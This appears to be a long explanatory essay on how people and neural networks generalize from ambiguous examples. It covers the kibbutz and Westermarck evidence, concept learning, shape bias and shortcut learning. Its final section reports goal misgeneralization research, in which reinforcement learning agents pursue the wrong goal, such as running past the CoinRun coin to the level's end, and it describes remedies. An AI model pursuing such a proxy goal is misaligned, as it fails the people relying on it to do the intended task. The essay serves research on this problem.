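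The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* reports that older children who saw their mother caring for a newborn felt strong altruism and strong sexual aversion toward that sibling, however long they then lived together. Younger children can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, and their feelings grew with the years they had shared a home. It took 14 to 16 years of living together to match the effect of seeing the mother with the baby.

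A simplified version of this rule gives each companion a kinship score *K*. If the child saw their mother caring for the companion as a newborn, *K* = 1. Otherwise *K* is the number of years together divided by 15, with a maximum of 1. The even growth over 15 years is an assumption made here.

| Companion | Genetic sibling? | Saw mother with the newborn? | Years together | *K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
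| Younger sister who left after two years | yes | yes | 2 | 1.0 |
| Older brother who stayed | yes | no | 15 | 1.0 |
| Older brother who left early | yes | no | 3 | 0.2 |
| Older adopted child | no | no | 15 | 1.0 |
| Kibbutz classmate | no | no | 18 | 1.0 |

The score is wrong about kinship in the last three rows. Lieberman and her colleagues found that time together predicted altruism and sexual aversion toward step-siblings and adoptive siblings even though people knew they weren't related, just as someone can still fear a garden spider they know is harmless.

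The longer younger siblings had lived with an older one, the more wrong they also thought consensual incest between two people they didn't know. Children don't get a label for that case at home, so this may be an example of an innate response shaping a moral opinion. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a smaller study, found no such effect for time spent living with a sibling of the other sex, although it did find one for time with a sibling of the same sex.

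Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides argue that culture can't explain their results, because everyone in the survey grew up under the same taboo but their feelings varied with their living arrangements. This argument works against a taboo that people absorb all at once, but parents teach it about particular people, by treating two children as brother and sister every day. A child who lives with an older stepbrother for fifteen years gets more of this teaching than one who lives with him for three, so the taboo could also produce this variation.

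### What kibbutz children reported

Shor and Simchai thought that marriage records were a poor measure of attraction, so they interviewed 60 people who had spent at least their first six years in a kibbutz children's house. A third reported strong attraction to at least one member of their group, another 20% reported moderate attraction, and 43% were indifferent. Only two, both women, described aversion.

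Few had acted on the attraction. Half of the 60 said they hadn't wanted to damage the group, and many remembered hearing that such relationships were wrong. One woman had a relationship with a former classmate only when he visited her in New York, and it ended in Israel. Shor and Simchai therefore propose that people avoid romances within small, close groups they can't leave because a failed romance would hurt everybody in the group.

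In their statistical model, the odds of attraction were about 80 to 110 times higher in loosely knit groups than in close ones. An estimate that large from 60 people is very imprecise. Interviewees also often called their close groups "siblinglike", so the measure of closeness may partly reflect the feeling Westermarck wanted to explain.

Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell replied that most of the interviewees had grown up in a "kibbutz lite", with more time at home, and that the findings supported Westermarck. Shor and Simchai answered in *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012) that they had interviewed only people who had slept, eaten and showered communally until at least the age of six. Other critics suspected that interviewees had exaggerated their attraction to their peers to please the interviewers. Shor and Simchai think the bias more likely runs the other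 way, because kibbutz society disapproved of such attraction.

Lieberman and Lobel then surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim and reached the opposite conclusion. Men reported less attraction to the women they had lived with longest, but women reported more attraction to the men they had lived with longest. On a scale from −10 to 10, the men's average attraction to their former classmates was −2.05 in one sample and −1.39 in the other.

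Shor argues that the two studies disagree less than they seem to. For example, a man who rated one former classmate 6 and five others −4 would average −2.3, which looks like mild aversion, but Shor and Simchai would have counted him as attracted. Lieberman and Lobel also asked about present feelings, often years after the group had dispersed, while Shor and Simchai's interviews focused on adolescence.

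Neither study compared classmates with ordinary acquaintances, so neither shows how much growing up together reduced attraction. However, some interviewees said they were less attracted to classmates than to others. There is reasonably good evidence that childhood companionship often weakens attraction, but poor evidence that it reliably produces disgust.

The hardest finding for Westermarck's hypothesis is that people rated sex between a brother and sister as much more wrong than sex between two kibbutz classmates. On Lieberman and Lobel's scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), the average ratings were 3.76 for siblings and 8.86 for classmates. Kibbutz children lived apart from their siblings and had few chances to see their mother care for a newborn, so the rule in the table should often give a classmate a higher kinship score than a brother.

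Lieberman and Lobel suspected that people overstated their disgust at sibling incest to seem normal. Shor suggests that a mother might have carried a trace of the baby's scent from breastfeeding, which would preserve the idea of an innate cue. But he also offers the simpler explanation that kibbutz society had a strong taboo against incest and only a milder one against romance between classmates.

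### A cue that nobody had to learn

In the terms used for learned evaluators, kinship is the intended concept and growing up together is a correlate of it. An adopted brother fits the correlate but not the concept, and the aversion appears to follow the correlate. If Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides are right, the aversion otherwise differs from a trained evaluator, because no child learns from labels that companions make bad partners. Natural selection would have fixed the cue long before, and the child would learn only which people satisfy it.

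The ambiguity is then in the ancestral environment. When nearly all close companions were siblings, selection would have favored "avoid siblings" and "avoid companions" about equally, just as a thousand bites from visible spiders can't distinguish a concept of danger from a concept of spider shape. But selection changes which genes survive over many generations, so it is weak evidence about which concept one brain would learn in one lifetime. If Shor and Simchai are right, people learn the avoidance from disapproval, warnings and the prospect of embarrassment, so the labels come from society.

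Part of the proposed rule may need learning in either case. A child cannot notice that its mother is caring for a newborn until it has learned which woman is its mother. An innate rule about siblings would therefore depend on an earlier attachment, perhaps one formed somewhat like a chick's.

Observational data can't separate these accounts, because nobody can assign children at random to homes, customs and companions. In the kibbutzim, upbringing and disapproval both discouraged marriage within the group. In Taiwan, custom favoured the marriages, but it also gave the brides low status and had them marry their adoptive brothers. The records from both places also fit other innate cues. According to *Beyond Westermarck*, people may have been avoiding anyone who shared their mothering.

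Habituation, a loss of interest in whatever is familiar, could produce much the same records without any mechanism specific to kin. Habituation should affect adults who meet at 25 and share a house for a decade as well as children who live together from birth, whereas Westermarck's mechanism should affect mainly the children. Chicks allow a much cleaner test, because an experimenter can hatch them in the dark and choose the first thing they see.

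## Ambiguous examples given to people and to neural networks

Fear and family feeling matter to the person who has them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the feeling. Psychologists also study concepts that do not matter to the participants, such as an invented species of cartoon amoeba. Researchers can give similar examples to a neural network and see whether it classifies new cases as people do.

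### Short rules are easier to learn

The length of a program in bits is hard to calculate for a real concept. For concepts made of yes/no features, a more practical measure of simplicity is Boolean complexity, the number of feature mentions in the shortest logical formula equivalent to the concept. For example, "dangerous and near, or dangerous but not near" mentions features four times, but it means the same as "dangerous", so its Boolean complexity is 1. Some of the 256 evaluators in the spider example can only be written with much longer formulas.

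| The evaluator raises the alarm when | Boolean complexity |
|---|---|
| the spider is dangerous | 1 |
| all three features are present | 3 |
| shape and nearness are both present or both absent | 4 |
| an odd number of features is present | 10 |

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins sorted the concepts that have three features and four positive examples into six types. People found one type easy, one harder, three harder still and about equal, and one hardest. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman pointed out that the shortest formulas for the six types mention features 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 times, which matches that order. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* reports his test of 41 types of concept on 215 people. Each concept was a species of amoeba, and the amoebas differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. People saw all the possible amoebas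 on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, with members of the species in the upper half, and then judged one at a time whether each amoeba belonged to the species.

The share of correct answers fell as Boolean complexity rose, and people did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together the two effects explained about half of the variation in performance. The complexity values are approximate, because no practical method always finds the shortest formula. Feldman's formula for "no more than one of A, B and C is present" has six mentions of features, but the equivalent "A is absent and so is B or C, or B and C are both absent" has five.

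Participants in this experiment did not have to extrapolate, because the first screen showed every amoeba. The result is good evidence that short concepts are easier to learn, but weaker evidence that people choose the shortest of several concepts that fit. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* proposes that people may settle on the simplest category consistent with their examples. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) thought Feldman's result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts.

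### Children and shape

People often rely on shape when deciding which objects a name applies to. In the usual task, an adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of several other objects are also daxes. One has the same shape but is made of a different material, and another is made of the same material but has a different shape. Landau, Smith and Jones found in 1988 that two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all gave shape more weight than size or texture, a tendency called the shape bias. The bias grew stronger with age, and in young children it was much stronger when the object had a name than when they grouped things that went together.

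Children's preference for shape depends so much on naming that it may not carry over to what they fear or enjoy. It may also be partly learned. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) cites studies in which researchers gave very young children a shape bias by intensively teaching them new categories.

### Examples that a teacher chooses

Someone learning a word can also ask why the teacher chose these examples. Suppose a child sees three Dalmatians and hears each one called a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian or dog, but if it meant dog, a teacher picking dogs at random would be unlikely to pick three Dalmatians.

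Under the size principle, if a concept covers *k* things and the teacher draws examples from it at random, each thing has probability 1/*k* of being drawn. Suppose 10 of 100 dogs are Dalmatians. A given Dalmatian has probability 1/10 under the concept "Dalmatian" and 1/100 under the concept "dog", so each Dalmatian example favours "Dalmatian" by 10 to 1. Three examples favour it by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 to 1.

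The narrower concept often takes longer to describe, so the size principle and a preference for simplicity can favor different concepts. If "Dalmatian" takes 6 more bits to describe than "dog", simplicity favors "dog" by 2⁶ = 64 to 1 before any examples are seen.

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Odds if a teacher drew them from the feps | Odds if the child met them by chance and asked |
|---|---|---|
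| 0 | 64 to 1 for "dog" | 64 to 1 for "dog" |
| 1 | 6.4 to 1 for "dog" | 64 to 1 for "dog" |
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 64 to 1 for "dog" |
| 3 | 16 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 64 to 1 for "dog" |

People behave roughly as the middle column predicts. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) tested the idea in three experiments with adults and children. According to a summary by Spencer, Perone and colleagues, people who heard a new name for one Dalmatian extended it to all sorts of dogs, while people who heard it for three Dalmatians extended it only to other Dalmatians.

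The last column differs because the examples were not drawn from the concept. If the child happens to meet a Dalmatian and somebody confirms that it is a fep, both concepts predict that answer with certainty, so the odds don't change. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this condition too. According to the textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions*, a teacher who knew the word picked all three examples in one version, and in the other the teacher picked one and the learner picked two. People generalized more narrowly when the teacher picked all three. Lewis and Frank repeated the comparison in five experiments, four of them online, and found a smaller effect in the same direction overall.

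Shocks and tastes don't meet the condition. Three bites from similar spiders are evidence about the spiders that live nearby, but they don't favour a narrow concept by 1,000 to 1, because nobody picked those spiders from among the dangerous things to illustrate danger. Volunteers in a fear experiment, however, know that a researcher chose the pictures. If they reason as word learners do, their fear could spread less widely than it would after three accidents, and laboratory results would then be a poor guide to fears acquired in ordinary life.

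### Rules and extra features

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, use a puzzle to separate two ways of generalizing. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", then has to name a green circle. Colour and shape fit the two labels equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner favours. People would be expected to say "fep" because of the shape bias.

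If the learner also sees a purple diamond called a "fep", shape alone no longer separates daxes from feps, but colour does. The shortest rule is "green things are daxes", and a learner who uses it calls the green circle a dax. Dasgupta and colleagues say that people typically do this, but they rely on earlier research and tested nobody themselves. A learner who judges by overall resemblance is still equally likely to choose either label, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps.

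The labels fit both "green things are daxes" and "green diamonds are daxes". The second rule is longer but narrower, so the size principle would eventually favour it if a teacher kept choosing green diamonds to illustrate "dax".

Dasgupta and colleagues tested a small network on a version of this puzzle, training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was the word "film". In every condition, the test reviews paired one sentiment with the word "film", a combination that did not appear in the training data.

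| Reviews with the test sentiment in training | Reviews with the opposite sentiment in training | Correct on the test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| none contain "film" | all contain "film" | 19.7% |
| none contain "film" | none contain "film" | 84% |
| none contain "film" | half contain "film" | 30.1% |

In the first condition, the network relied mostly on the word, which is easier to detect than sentiment. In the second, it had not seen the word in training and performed well. The third condition corresponds to the puzzle with the purple diamond. The rule that worked in the second condition would still have fitted every training review, but accuracy fell by 54 points because the network also used the word.

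The same thing happened with a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. A network trained to sort faces by sex classified about 75% of blond men correctly when Dasgupta and colleagues removed all the blond women from its training data, and about 60% when they left them in. Removing labelled cases made the network more accurate on unlabelled ones, unlike in the spider example, where more kinds of label could only narrow the choice.

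These networks were fairly small and trained from scratch on one task. Their results are evidence against the idea that a network always finds the shortest rule that fits, but not about a model that has already learned from billions of sentences.

### Texture and shape

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people and image classifiers on pictures in which shape and texture belong to different things, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People identified the pictures by shape about 96% of the time, while networks of that period mostly identified them by texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, did so in 70–80% of trials.

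The usual score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives the shape answer for 200 of the test's 1,280 pictures, the texture answer for 600, and something else for the other 480. Its shape bias is 200/800 = 25%, because the calculation excludes the 480 wrong answers.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find several faults with this test. A network whose answers match the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, though the second recognizes both cues far better. The original pictures are also hard to read, because the texture hides the shape in some and is unclear in others.

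Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in pictures from the old test and from a new one of their own. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the old pictures, agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture. If people can't tell what a texture is, they will naturally answer by shape, so the old test probably exaggerates how much people prefer shape. For the new pictures, which show one cue at a time, agreement was 0.98 on shape and 0.80 on texture. Standard classifiers identified 46% of the new shape pictures and 63% of the new texture pictures, so texture was still easier for them.

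Background texture also distorts the score. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the conflicting texture from the background increased ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training meant to encourage attention to shape would have.

Later networks have moved closer to people. ViT-22B, a very large image network that Google researchers described in 2023, answered by shape 87% of the time on the original test. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training networks on images that mimic the way human sight develops. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image networks still relied mainly on texture, while networks that also received guidance from language shifted markedly toward shape. That experiment used a small collection of low-resolution images, so it is weak evidence about the much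 larger models that now combine vision and language. It does show that image networks' preference for texture depends on what they learn from.

### Cues that people could not use

Geirhos's test compares people who have spent decades looking at objects with networks trained on photographs for days, so it can't separate differences between the learners from differences in their experience. Malhotra and colleagues reduced this problem by teaching people and a network the same new categories. The images were figures made of coloured patches, in five categories, and two cues indicated the category. One cue was the overall shape. The other differed between groups of 25 people and was the position of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. The network was a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs.

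New images then separated the cues. Some combined the shape of one category with the other cue from a second category, and some had only one cue. With the first three alternatives to shape, people relied on shape. When only the other cue was present, they scored 20–24%, compared with 20% for guessing. The network relied more on the other cue. Malhotra and colleagues also simulated an ideal statistical learner for comparison, and it learned both cues.

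They then made shape less reliable by giving only 80% of the training images a meaningful shape, while the other cue was always present. The network came to depend almost entirely on the more reliable cue. People still scored 18–24% when that cue appeared by itself, so they had learned nothing measurable about it.

The results were different for the colour of the whole figure. Of the 25 people who could use either colour or shape, 13 relied on colour and 12 on shape. When shape became less reliable, 18 relied on colour and 7 on shape. No participant switched cues partway through. The group average made it look as if people used both cues at once, so it was misleading in the same way as the averaged fear gradients.

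Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network trained on pictures with scrambled textures acquires a shape bias. Malhotra and colleagues repeated their own experiment with such a network. It used shape more, but it still favoured the non-shape cue when that cue was more reliable, even when they trained only the last of its 50 layers.

In a further experiment, no image had a consistent shape, so the other cue was the only one.

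| The only cue | People's accuracy on new images (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants what to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. People still did no better than chance with the single segment and the single patch, although only ten people took each version. Malhotra and colleagues think working memory is the obstacle, because participants must compare the colours of five segments with what they remember of earlier figures.

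One objection is that the participants had a lifetime's experience of identifying things by shape. That could explain why they preferred shape when it was available, but it doesn't easily explain why they failed when shape was absent and somebody had told them the answer.

### Language models and logical puzzles

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models puzzles much like Feldman's in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They took 112 rules from an earlier experiment in which people had to work out what an invented word such as "wudsy" meant. Objects differed in size, colour and shape. Some rules concerned only the object itself, such as "blue or small", while others compared it with the objects around it, such as "the same colour as another object". About 22 people had attempted each list of roughly 75 objects, and the models received the same lists described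 in words.

On the last quarter of each list, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time for the simpler kind of rule, and people were right 93.2% of the time. For rules about other objects, GPT-4 was right 73.7% of the time and people 79.2%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models would very likely do better, but a higher score would not show which rules they use.

Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule, and its answers matched that rule for about 96% of the objects. They compared these rules with those of a Bayesian model, a program with built-in logical operations and a preference for short formulas. For the simpler rules, the Bayesian model's final rule was equivalent to the true one 82% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to string together descriptions of the objects it had seen. When the true rule was "blue or small", for example, it proposed small triangles and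 small rectangles, a rule that fit only 70% of the labels.

The Bayesian model's rules were shorter, but it predicted people's answers less well. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma, a small, openly released language model from Google, further on people's answers. It then explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers on new lists, significantly more than the Bayesian model. They suggest that people may not prefer short rules as strongly as Feldman's result implies, and may add pieces to a rule to fit each new example.

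The suggestion is plausible but far from established. The comparison tests how well the models predict people's answers, and nobody has a reliable record of the rules people actually used. Both the language model and the Bayesian model had also learned from human answers. The language model did well on 20 rules that Loo and colleagues held back from training, but those rules shared components with the training rules. The training made almost no difference on two rules about majority and minority colours.

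Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, measured how language models' accuracy depends on the number of logical or arithmetical operations needed to express a concept. They gave the models 20 labelled examples of an invented number word, then asked about a new case. In one set of examples, Alice having 3 of 10 apples is labelled as not having "bnik" of them, and having 10 of 15 is labelled as having "bnik" of them. As the number of operations rose from one, as in "fewer than 5", to five, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for one small model and from 90% to 74% for the largest, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The trend for the largest model rests on five averages and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065).

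Like Feldman's experiment, this one measures how hard concepts are to learn more than which concept a learner picks when several fit. Wang and colleagues excluded any complex concept that nearly coincided with a simpler one, because they could not have told which of the two a model had learned. The excluded pairs would show what a model does when the labels fit both concepts.

### Which preferences people and networks share

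Both people and networks find longer logical formulas harder to learn, at least when the features are already available to them. Wang and colleagues cite similar results for networks trained from scratch on Boolean concepts. This shared preference for shorter formulas rules out absurd evaluators, such as one that flags an input when an odd number of features is present. It doesn't help distinguish between concepts that each use a single feature, which are the ones people usually worry about.

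People and neural networks differ in what they can use as a single feature. "Has a red segment" and "is red all over" both have a Boolean complexity of 1, but people performed at chance on one and almost perfectly on the other, while a network learned both. Dasgupta's networks also used a second feature when one was enough, whereas people usually stay with one, though Loo's results make it less certain that they always do. When the evidence favoured another cue, Malhotra's participants largely kept to shape while the network changed. Whether keeping to the original preference helps or hurts depends on whether that preference was right.

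People also draw conclusions from a teacher's choice of examples. A network trained in the ordinary way to match labels gets no information about why the teacher chose those examples, so three Dalmatians called "dog" give it only three correct labels. A language model trained on many conversations in which people explain things to one another may have learned to make the same inference people do, but none of these studies tested that.

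These differences make it harder for people to anticipate what a network will learn. Someone who checks training images for misleading cues will notice that every wolf stands in snow, because a background is easy to see, but is unlikely to notice a patch that always has the same colour in the same place. Malhotra's participants could not use that cue even after being told about it, while the network learned to use it without help.

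## Image classifiers and game-playing agents trained on cues that coincide

In ordinary training data, nobody knows how many cues coincide or which of them a network has used. Researchers therefore build datasets in which two cues agree on all or nearly all training examples, then test the trained network on examples where the cues disagree. Most of the well-known experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks that are small by today's standards. Researchers have since reproduced reliance on the unintended cue in game-playing agents and examined how many examples with disagreeing cues are needed to remove it.

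### A digit above a vehicle

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or a truck. In all 50,000 training images, a zero came with a car and a one came with a truck, so a network could get every label right by looking at either half.

Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on images with a digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a random image. Replacing the vehicles changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence, while replacing the digits made their scores unrelated to the correct answer. One of the four networks reached 95.4% with only the vehicles, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

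That figure also shows a weakness in the experiment, because the digits were a slightly better cue than the vehicles. Harshay Shah and colleagues therefore repeated it with artificial data in which every cue was perfect. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the two classes. If high values mean "yes" and low values mean "no", the boundary needs one piece. If the values fall into five bands that alternate between "yes" and "no", it needs four. Given one single-piece cue and 249 banded ones, the networks used only the single-piece cue. When the researchers removed it, networks learned the banded cues and again classified everything correctly.

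The networks still relied on the simple cue even when this lowered their accuracy. When the simple cue could be right only 95% of the time and several banded cues were always right, the networks reached about 95% accuracy. An extensive search over training settings didn't help. Neither did combining the votes of several networks, because each had learned the same simple cue.

These results are strong evidence that the bias can be extreme, but weak evidence about how often it is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations rely on partly synthetic data because "feature" has no general definition and is easier to define in that data than in an ordinary photograph, which isn't divided into a separate top and bottom half.

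### Predictive cues and available cues

Counting the pieces of a boundary also leaves out an important factor, which is how easily a network can extract each cue from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a cue's availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably the cue indicates the label. A tiny watermark on every picture of a cat would be perfectly predictive but might not be very available. Grass behind most pictures of cows would be less predictive but much more available.

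They generated examples from two hidden numbers, each of which indicated the label 90% of the time, and then strengthened the signal that carried one of them. Both cues need only a single cut, so they are equally simple by the earlier measure, but networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. When one signal was 64 times stronger but right only 85% of the time, networks relied on it more than an ideal statistical learner would, and this excess was larger in deeper networks.

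Hermann and colleagues also analysed a simplified network mathematically. If *a* is the strength of a cue's signal and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *a* × *μ*. A cue that is right 90% of the time has *μ* = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has *μ* = 1.04. The network therefore favours the less predictive cue once its signal is more than about 1.24 times as strong. Signal strength makes no difference in a network without nonlinear units, but nearly all modern networks have them. The analysis depends on several approximations, and it shows which cue the network favours but not how large the preference is in practice.

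The same thing happened with a standard image network trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. The network favoured the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better. "The colour of the circle" and "the colour of the square" are equally long descriptions, so counting bits or logical terms could not have predicted this. The kind of simplicity that matters here depends partly on how the concept appears in the input, much as doubling the strength of the shape signal made the single artificial neuron favour the shape-tracker.

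This helps explain why networks often classify a photograph by its background, which usually covers more of the picture than the object. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds and varied how often the background matched the bird. As matches became more common, accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much further than it would have for an ideal learner. Making the birds larger, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy again.

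A cue's availability has been harder to separate from its correlation with the label in measurements. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a misleading cue rises as the cue becomes more closely correlated with the label. The paper's tests on bird pictures also showed that the measure can miss a second misleading cue that the network learns later. Developers can set the two properties separately in artificial data, but can't easily separate them in real-world data.

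### The coin at the end of the level

A game-playing agent can fail in the same way, except that it may do the wrong thing skilfully. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. Its designers wanted to test whether agents could handle unseen levels, and the coin's position was just part of the layout.

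In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 different levels, deliberately placing the coin against the wall at the right-hand end of each. The agents got a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned identical rewards. In the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

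Counting coins doesn't directly show how often an agent pursued each goal, because an agent running to the right will pick up some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could easily come from dying less often. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

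Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the coin a little less often than that, so it may have influenced them slightly. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it much less often. Variety helped more slowly in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, which could appear anywhere in a region around the top right corner during training. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

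Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, so it favoured colour, whereas people naming objects usually favour shape. In another game, agents had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. Agents trained where keys were scarce collected every key when keys were plentiful, even though half the keys were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many they held.

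Describing these agents as pursuing a goal is an interpretation, and Langosco and colleagues tried to make it testable. They compared how well a path through a grid could be explained by an agent seeking a reward or by a simple device reacting to whatever was in front of it. Their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-seeking, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The researchers had constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to earn a low reward but does not formally specify what counts as low.

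### What the policy learned and what the value function learned

The CoinRun agents had a shared visual network that fed two learned parts, a policy that chose the moves and a value function that estimated future reward. Training used those estimates to improve the policy. Either part could have produced the preference for the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues tested them separately.

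On 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin, the value function's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The value function had therefore learned to track the end of the level, which coincided with the coin in training.

Then they made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the policy had been aiming for the same spot, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value function had learned something like "be at the wall" and the policy something like "move right". The wall was solid during training, so no reward had ever distinguished the two.

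So the preference lay in both the value function and the policy, in different forms. An agent that chose each move by consulting its value function would have stayed at the wall. Choosing that way is closer to how a brain weighs up plans in Byrnes's account. But when a separate policy chooses the moves, correcting the evaluator may not correct the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues likewise warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its value function were correct. Behaviour alone is also an unreliable guide to what an evaluator has learned, because in the first test the agent would have run to the right whether its value function was correct or not.

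### How many diverging levels are enough

An agent can learn the wrong cue even when two cues coincide only most of the time. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step games in which it could collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Monsters were nearly always around in the first 25 steps. In 200-step games, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, although shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved as intended.

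In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how many diverging cases an agent needs. In their main game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. When the cheese is in the corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn the same reward, but in most levels with the cheese elsewhere they earn different rewards.

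Suppose reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and the cheese lies outside the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99, while a mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1. If training stops as soon as a policy comes within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well produce the mouse that goes to the corner. The goal-environment ambiguity lemma covers only goals that agree exactly in training, but a similar problem can arise when they agree in almost all levels.

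The proposed remedy is to train the agent to minimize regret, the difference between the reward it gets in a level and the most it could have got. A second program, the adversary, looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest and presents those more often. A mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when the cheese is somewhere off its route. The adversary would therefore choose levels with the cheese off that route until the mouse learned to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its reward on any mixture of the available levels is within the same margin of the best possible.

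The results were good but uneven. The researchers varied the share of diverging levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten and tested the agents only on diverging levels.

- With the cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training, which samples levels at random, went wrong until about 10% of levels diverged. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%.
- In a second game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the dish was the correlate, ordinary training needed only about 1%.
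- In a version of the game with keys and chests, ordinary training again needed about 10%, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

The last failure came from estimating regret. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the highest possible reward in a level, so the method used the highest reward the agent had achieved there. If a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is zero when its true regret is two, and the adversary passes over a level the agent should practise. When the researchers supplied the true maximum instead, the most flexible adversary succeeded in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was diverging.

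Langosco and colleagues' 2% was therefore not a general threshold, and the share needed depends on the game and the training method. Regret-based training still needs labels on diverging cases. Its adversary can find those cases efficiently, but only if they can be generated in training, and the reward must be correct when they occur.

### Looking for several concepts and asking which is meant

Another approach is to keep the learner from settling on one concept too early. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a thin drain visible in their chest X-rays because doctors have already started treatment, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain rather than the disease. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method, DivDis, that would learn to detect both, then have someone specify which one the labels were meant to mark.

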